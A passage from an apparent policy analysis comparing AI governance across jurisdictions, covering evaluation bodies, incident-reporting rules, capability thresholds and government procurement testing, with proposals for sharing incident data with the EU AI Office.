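| Evaluation bodies | Work plans, staff and equipment | Power to act on findings, outside the EU |
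| Incident reports | Definitions, forms and deadlines | A body that combines reports about different developers |
| Bans | Bans on harmful uses, such as manipulation | Capability thresholds and tests for breaches |
| Government purchasing | Evidence that suppliers must provide | Acceptance of one another's checks |

Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have set up an evaluation body, at least on paper, though India's had not begun work by October. Only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. If Britain's institute discovered that a model helps people make a biological weapon, it would have no legal means to stop the model's release. This power depends on law rather than skill, so a parliament could grant it without waiting for an international agreement. It would risk making developers less willing to cooperate, as some already are with the AI Office.

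Incident reporting needs more work. Schwab and colleagues consider a duty to report complete if it specifies who must receive the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if nobody sends it. Only three provisions in the sample, two in EU law and one covering AI in Brazil's courts, set both a deadline and a consequence. India, Israel and South Korea rely largely on channels built for other problems, such as cyberattacks or financial crime, so an AI failure there that leaks no data and moves no money may not trigger a report. No binding rule in the sample covers near misses, and no institution would notice the same fault in models from three different companies.

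A shared form with common definitions would be an easy start, and the OECD has already proposed 29 criteria for one. Agreeing on which models to cover would be harder. South Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and a model there must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A developer could therefore have to give the EU a full risk assessment for a model that falls outside South Korea's rules for the most powerful systems.

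Government purchasing may produce results fastest, because ministries can change their requirements for suppliers without a new law. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires tests before a system goes into use and after a major update. If Australia, Canada and Singapore asked for the same evidence, a developer could prepare it once for all four countries. Developers that did not want government contracts could ignore the requirement.

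Until other members have powers of their own, they could rely on the EU's. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries keep databases of serious incidents, using the Code of Practice's categories of harm, and share the entries with the AI Office. If Kenya found that a model had helped criminals empty bank accounts, it could not compel the developer to explain. The AI Office could investigate and, in a serious case, restrict the model in Europe, but it has a small staff and can act only on models offered in the EU. Kenya would also have no right to see what the developer told the AI Office.
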